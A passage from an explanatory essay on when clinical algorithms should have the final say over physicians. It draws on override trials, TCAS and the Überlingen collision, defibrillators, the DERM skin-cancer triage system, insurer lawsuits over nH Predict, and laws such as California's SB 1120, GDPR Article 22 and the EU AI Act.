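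A panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red signals. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42, and as neutral in the other 40. The officers followed it completely in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The panel considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these were among the 918 cases where the advice was good, because the advice was unsafe or neutral in only 82 cases.

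Under-reliance was therefore far more common than automation bias in this trial, at least by the panel's standards. That would favour making the red signals harder to dismiss. But the trial had no group of patients for whom the tool's advice was binding, so it can't show whether binding advice would have helped more patients recover. The overrides were also made by clinical officers, so they don't show how well physicians would judge when to overrule the tool.

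### Loss of skill

Physicians who judge well when to overrule an algorithm may become worse at it after years of relying on one. The physicians interviewed for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* named this as a risk, though most did not fear losing their clinical autonomy.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported some direct evidence in 2025 from four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, physicians found adenomas in 28 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22 per cent in the three months afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas or the physicians may have been busier, but a loss of skill that large within three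 months would be worrying.

If the decline is real, these experiments may overstate how well physicians who train with AI will overrule it, because nearly all the physicians tested learned to diagnose without it. A hospital that wants its physicians to catch an algorithm's errors in ten years would then have to keep giving them cases to decide alone, even if this made some of today's decisions less accurate.

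### What the experiments leave out

Written cases are probably unfair to physicians. Someone has already interviewed and examined the patient and decided which findings to include, so the physician and the model start with the same information. In practice, the physician may notice things the model isn't told, such as that a patient is short of breath when he sits down or hesitates before saying how much he drinks. Agarwal and colleagues' finding about clinical histories suggests that such information matters, though their radiologists also read the histories from a file.

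Physicians also supply most of the reference answers. If the algorithm detects a disease that all five expert radiologists missed, the experiment counts the detection as an error. This may understate the algorithm's accuracy, and it will matter more as algorithms improve. A biopsy or the patient's later health would be a better standard where one is available.

Most of the results also come from older models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o have since been replaced, and GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best model. If newer models make fewer errors while physicians stay about as accurate, a larger share of overrides will be mistaken. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. But newer models might explain a disagreement more clearly, which could help physicians reject only the outputs that are wrong.

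The experiments also tested algorithms almost entirely as advisers. The physicians could reject an output without giving a reason, or never look at it. Making the output the default might prevent many of the careless rejections in the Kenyan clinics while still allowing the well-founded ones, but it might also increase automation bias.

### Which overrides the evidence supports

The evidence against giving physicians a general power to overrule the algorithm is clearest when the algorithm is more accurate than the physician, both have the same information, and the answer doesn't depend on the patient's values. Diagnosing written cases and reading X-rays that the algorithm confidently clears both meet these conditions. Even then, the evidence is about average physicians. About a fifth of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were more accurate than the algorithm, and a hospital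 that identified them would have little reason to let the algorithm overrule them.

The evidence for allowing overrides is stronger when the algorithm is uncertain, when the physician has relevant information that the algorithm lacks, or when she wants to add to its plan. These cases don't justify letting her reject any output she dislikes. The evidence for additions comes from a calculation, which a hospital could test by asking physicians to justify everything they remove from the algorithm's plan but nothing they add.

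Very little is known about decisions at the bedside, where the physician can examine the patient and watch how he responds to treatment. The trial most needed there would randomly assign comparable clinics to one of three rules: physicians may override a current system freely, they may override it only if they record their reasons, or they must follow its output. The trial would then follow patients long enough to see who recovers. An ethics committee would reasonably want strong evidence that the system was safe before allowing the third rule.

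## Where does an algorithm already have the final say, and where does the law forbid it?

Airline pilots already have to follow an algorithm's output, a rule that an ethics committee might hesitate to impose on clinicians. Large aircraft carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks other aircraft through their transponders. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which is only a warning. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

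*SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a European law that the CAA publishes for British aviation, requires pilots to follow the collision avoidance system's instruction immediately, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. The only exception is when following the instruction would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. Once a pilot reports the instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". During that time, the controller is not responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others that its manoeuvre affects.

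This is full practical authority, and a person has to carry out the instruction. According to guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, the crew disengage the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves. But the rule applies only once TCAS issues a resolution advisory, and until then the controller is in charge. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes pilots who ignored a controller after only a traffic advisory, or because of what they saw on the TCAS display, and explains that they were wrong.

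### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on board, instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigator BFU, reconstructs what followed. In the Tupolev's cockpit, one pilot pointed out that "It says 'climb'", and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev kept descending, and so did the Boeing, whose crew had obeyed TCAS. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

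According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the investigators found the international regulations on responding to TCAS ambiguous and criticised the Swiss air traffic service more widely than anyone else. It would therefore be unfair to say that the Tupolev's crew simply broke the rule. Safety specialists already knew about the danger. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which was in preparation when the aircraft collided, examined seven earlier events and concluded that all crews should follow resolution advisories. The present rule is unambiguous about which instruction prevails.

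### Why pilots should comply

Pilots have about half a minute to act, which is too short to get a third opinion when TCAS and the controller disagree. SKYbrary's *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* (2023) explains that TCAS updates the aircraft's relative positions much faster than even the best radar, so it has more current information than the controller. Everyone involved also wants to avoid a collision, whatever their other values.

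The most important reason is that TCAS coordinates two crews. The controller's instruction to the Tupolev to descend was fatal because TCAS had told the Boeing to descend too. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed safely below it. Two crews that independently choose to climb or descend with equal probability will go the same way half the time. A pilot therefore has a reason to obey TCAS even if she could judge the situation just as well herself, because the other crew is relying on her to do so.

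This reason rarely applies in medicine. When a physician refers a patient whom an algorithm would discharge, nobody else is acting on the assumption that she will follow the algorithm. Applbaum's transplant surgeon is an exception, because a national matching programme works only if surgeons accept its allocations. But most clinical disagreements concern one patient and can be resolved over hours or weeks, so the aviation example gives little support for making algorithms binding in an ordinary clinic.

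Crews don't always comply, even when the rule is clear. OPSGROUP, an organisation for people who work in flight operations, describes a EUROCONTROL study of a year of advisories over central Europe. Crews followed only 38 per cent of them correctly, and 34 per cent of aircraft manoeuvred in the wrong direction.

### Defibrillators in public places

Kerr and Gruben argued in *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers* (2019) that AI in some medical specialties has gone from supporting doctors' decisions to often making them. The automated external defibrillator found in railway stations, the most familiar medical device that decides for its user, is much older than that debate. It analyses the heart rhythm of a person who has collapsed to determine whether a shock could help. A shock can end ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps no blood, but it cannot restart a heart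 that has no electrical activity.

If an automated external defibrillator detects no rhythm that a shock could help, the rescuer cannot make it deliver a shock. If it detects such a rhythm, a semi-automatic model prompts the rescuer to press a button, and a fully automatic model gives a warning and then delivers the shock. The semi-automatic model therefore needs the rescuer's agreement to shock, while the fully automatic one has the final say unless somebody switches it off or removes the pads.

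Good evidence supports using these devices. In *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, the Public Access Defibrillation Trial Investigators (2004) randomly assigned 993 places, such as shopping centres and apartment blocks, to have volunteers trained either in resuscitation alone or in resuscitation and the use of defibrillators. Of the people whose hearts stopped, 30 of 128 survived where volunteers had defibrillators, compared with 15 of 107 where they did not.

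The volunteers could not have read a heart tracing, so the trial doesn't show that the device should overrule someone who can. *Automated External Defibrillators and Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Chan, Krumholz and colleagues, 2010) studied 11,695 patients in American hospitals. Survival was 16.3 per cent when staff used an automated device and 19.3 per cent when they did not. The hospitals didn't assign patients at random, but the devices may have lowered survival by making staff pause chest compressions while the device analysed the heart rhythm. Many hospital defibrillators have a manual mode in which a trained clinician decides. This fits Raz's view, on which the same device can have authority over a passer-by but not over a cardiologist.

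### DERM and the urgent skin cancer pathway

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, is the working system most like the mole example. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) describes how it works. A general practitioner who suspects skin cancer refers the patient urgently, and staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with the result and advice about when to seek help again, and no dermatologist has to look at the pictures. If DERM labels it cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case and decides what to do.

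DERM therefore has the final say only over discharge from the pathway. It can overrule a physician's suspicion, but an urgent referral is more a request to check for cancer than a diagnosis, since only 6 per cent of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer. The practitioner can also refer the patient again. NICE states that its guidance does not override professionals' responsibility to make appropriate decisions for each patient.

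*Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026), an independent assessment for NICE, pooled the published studies and found that DERM detected 96.1 per cent of cancers and correctly cleared 65.4 per cent of other lesions. If 60 of every 1,000 suitable lesions are cancers, DERM would discharge about 617 people, two of whom would have cancer. This agrees with the company's claim, reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026), that DERM is right 99.5 per cent of the time when it rules out cancer. At that cancer rate, however, discharging everyone would be right 94 per cent of the time.

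The comparison with dermatologists is less certain. In one study that NICE considered, DERM detected 94 per cent of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs detected 97 per cent. In another, DERM detected 96 per cent and dermatologists who saw patients in person detected 93.8 per cent, but DERM correctly cleared only 45 per cent of harmless lesions, compared with 77.4 per cent for the dermatologists. Neither study tested whether DERM was equivalent to the dermatologists. NICE's committee observed that the confidence intervals overlapped and found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, but this does not show that DERM is as sensitive as the dermatologists.

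NICE also reports that clinicians who checked DERM's decisions at two NHS trusts overturned 40 to 50 per cent of its proposed discharges, or roughly 250 to 310 of the 617. Almost none of those patients can have had cancer if the pooled figures are right. NICE's assessors estimated that a second reading might raise the detection rate from 95 to 98 per cent, which is about two more cancers per 1,000 lesions. These figures come from different studies, but together they suggest that the clinicians keep some 150 people on the pathway for each extra cancer they find. On that estimate, the second reading is worthwhile if a missed cancer is 500 times as bad as a needless review, but not if it is 99 times as bad. The clinicians may also have had other reasons for keeping patients, since DERM recognises only a few kinds of harmless lesion and some of the others need treatment.

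NICE requires a professional to check DERM's result for patients with black or brown skin. Nobody in one of the main studies had black skin, and only 1 per cent of participants in the other did. Skin Analytics' later data showed no missed cancers among people with black or brown skin, but the numbers were small. The company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes software that automatically sends these patients to a clinician if DERM would have discharged them, which happens with about 2 to 4 per cent of all patients. About a quarter of lesions are unsuitable for DERM, including those under hair or nails and those on the palms and soles.

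The other safeguards apply to everyone. NICE requires regular monitoring of DERM's accuracy and informed consent from patients. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with second readings and to move to autonomous use once they are confident. These conditions are in tension with Skin Analytics' statement that DERM may make clinical decisions "without oversight", because someone has to monitor the outcomes of its discharges even though no dermatologist has to approve each one.

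The permission is also provisional. NICE's draft guidance of August 2024, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, proposed more research before any NHS use. The final guidance of May 2025 instead allowed use for three years while the company collects evidence. NICE kept that recommendation when it reviewed the guidance in March 2026, but its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* no longer classes a comparison between DERM and dermatologists working from photographs as essential evidence. This change is questionable because Raz's normal justification thesis would require that comparison before DERM's verdict replaced the dermatologists'.

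Hospitals are adopting DERM quickly. Stanciuc reported on 8 October 2026 that 25 NHS trusts already used it and that all 18 trusts in the South East would start that autumn. Skin Analytics has announced a version that works on an ordinary smartphone without the magnifying lens. NICE's guidance does not cover that version, and the accuracy figures for DERM may not apply to it.

### Insurers and nH Predict

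DERM's makers say it can make decisions alone. American health insurers deny that their software makes decisions alone, but patients have sued them, alleging that the software overruled treating physicians.

The best-known case concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in 2023. According to their complaint, Lokken, who was 91, was recovering in a nursing home from a broken leg and ankle when the insurer stopped paying, although his doctors thought he needed more care. His family paid about $150,000 for the rest of his care. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians' judgement, and that the software has an error rate of 90 per cent.

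That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also states that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. So of every 1,000 people denied care, about two appeal and fewer than two win, and we can infer almost nothing about the other 998 from those results. Patients with the clearest cases may be the most likely to appeal. But a low rate of appeals doesn't show that the other denials were right, since many of these patients are old, ill and short of money.

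UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. But Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023) that managers set staff a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the length the software predicted, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay. If the report is accurate, staff had very little discretion to depart from the prediction, even though the company calls the software a guide.

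In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law displaced them. He allowed the plaintiffs to pursue claims for breach of contract, since the insurer had promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling did not establish whether nH Predict had made the decisions or how often it was wrong. A Senate subcommittee's report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The rise is worrying, but these figures don't show that software caused it.

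Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, has since begun using AI itself. Under its WISeR model, which started in six states in January 2026, private companies review requests for certain treatments, such as knee surgery for arthritis and implanted nerve stimulators. The companies may use AI, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's criteria. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay, so the software's designers and the clinicians who check it both work for a business that gains from refusals.

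### Four systems compared

| System | Accuracy | Reasons | Answerability | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Strong: faster position data than the controller has | Weak at the time, but the rule and its purpose are public | Strong: the rule says when the controller's responsibility ends, and investigators examine accidents | Strong: aviation law binds pilots to it |
| Public defibrillator | Strong compared with a bystander, doubtful compared with a hospital team | Partial: experts can check the recorded rhythm afterwards | Partial: the maker answers for the device and the owner for its upkeep | Strong within its purpose: regulators approve it for public use |
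| DERM | Good, but not shown to equal dermatologists, and little tested on dark skin | Partial: a suspected diagnosis without an argument | Partial: hospitals and the company monitor results, but no dermatologist need have seen the case | Conditional: three years, with patients' consent |
| nH Predict, as the plaintiffs describe it | Unknown | Weak: a predicted length of stay | Weak: patients can appeal, but few do | Disputed: the contract promised decisions by clinicians |

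TCAS scores well although it gives the crew no reasons, which suggests that reasons matter less when there is no time to read them. This doesn't apply to nH Predict as the plaintiffs describe it, because an insurer has days to explain why it wants to end a patient's care. The insurer's interests also conflict with the patient's.

### A human decision or a human signature?

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system only sped up routine payments. If the figures are right, doctors signed every rejection without having time to decide any of them, which a law that requires only a signature would permit.

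California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter and forbids health insurers to let software "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent professional may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law sets no minimum time for this review, so regulators would have to look at how reviewers work to tell whether a human is really making the decision.

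The law restricts automated refusals but lets insurers approve treatment automatically. That seems right, because wrongly refusing treatment can harm a patient's health, which is worse than an insurer losing money on a wrong approval. But SB 1120 applies to insurers' reviews, and it would not stop a hospital from letting an algorithm discharge a patient.

Nebraska forbids insurers to make an algorithm the "sole basis" of a denial, but a reviewer might satisfy that rule by glancing at the file and agreeing with the algorithm. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally and exercise independent medical judgement. Federal rules for private Medicare plans require a decision based on the individual patient, and in 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that a prediction from other patients' data was not enough to end someone's care.

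In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision to send home a patient with suspected cancer would probably have such an effect. Having a person sign off on the decision is not enough to avoid the article. Under regulators' guidance, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where lenders drew heavily on it. A hospital whose staff nearly always accept an algorithm's output might face the same argument.

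Article 22 allows automated medical decisions that use health data if the patient explicitly consents, or if a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require suitable safeguards. A patient who consents therefore gives up a human decision at the start, though she may be able to ask for one later. Britain rewrote its version of the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which applies a test of "meaningful human involvement" and keeps special limits on decisions that use health data. DERM's consent forms may therefore matter legally as well as ethically.

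Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include most medical devices that use AI, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The duties for AI in medical devices were due to begin in August 2027, but a new EU law has postponed them to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

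Article 14 does not require a person to make or sign each decision. It does require two people to verify a result before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. A hospital could comply by giving a trained dermatologist the means to monitor an algorithm's discharges and the power to reverse them, without having her examine each patient before discharge.
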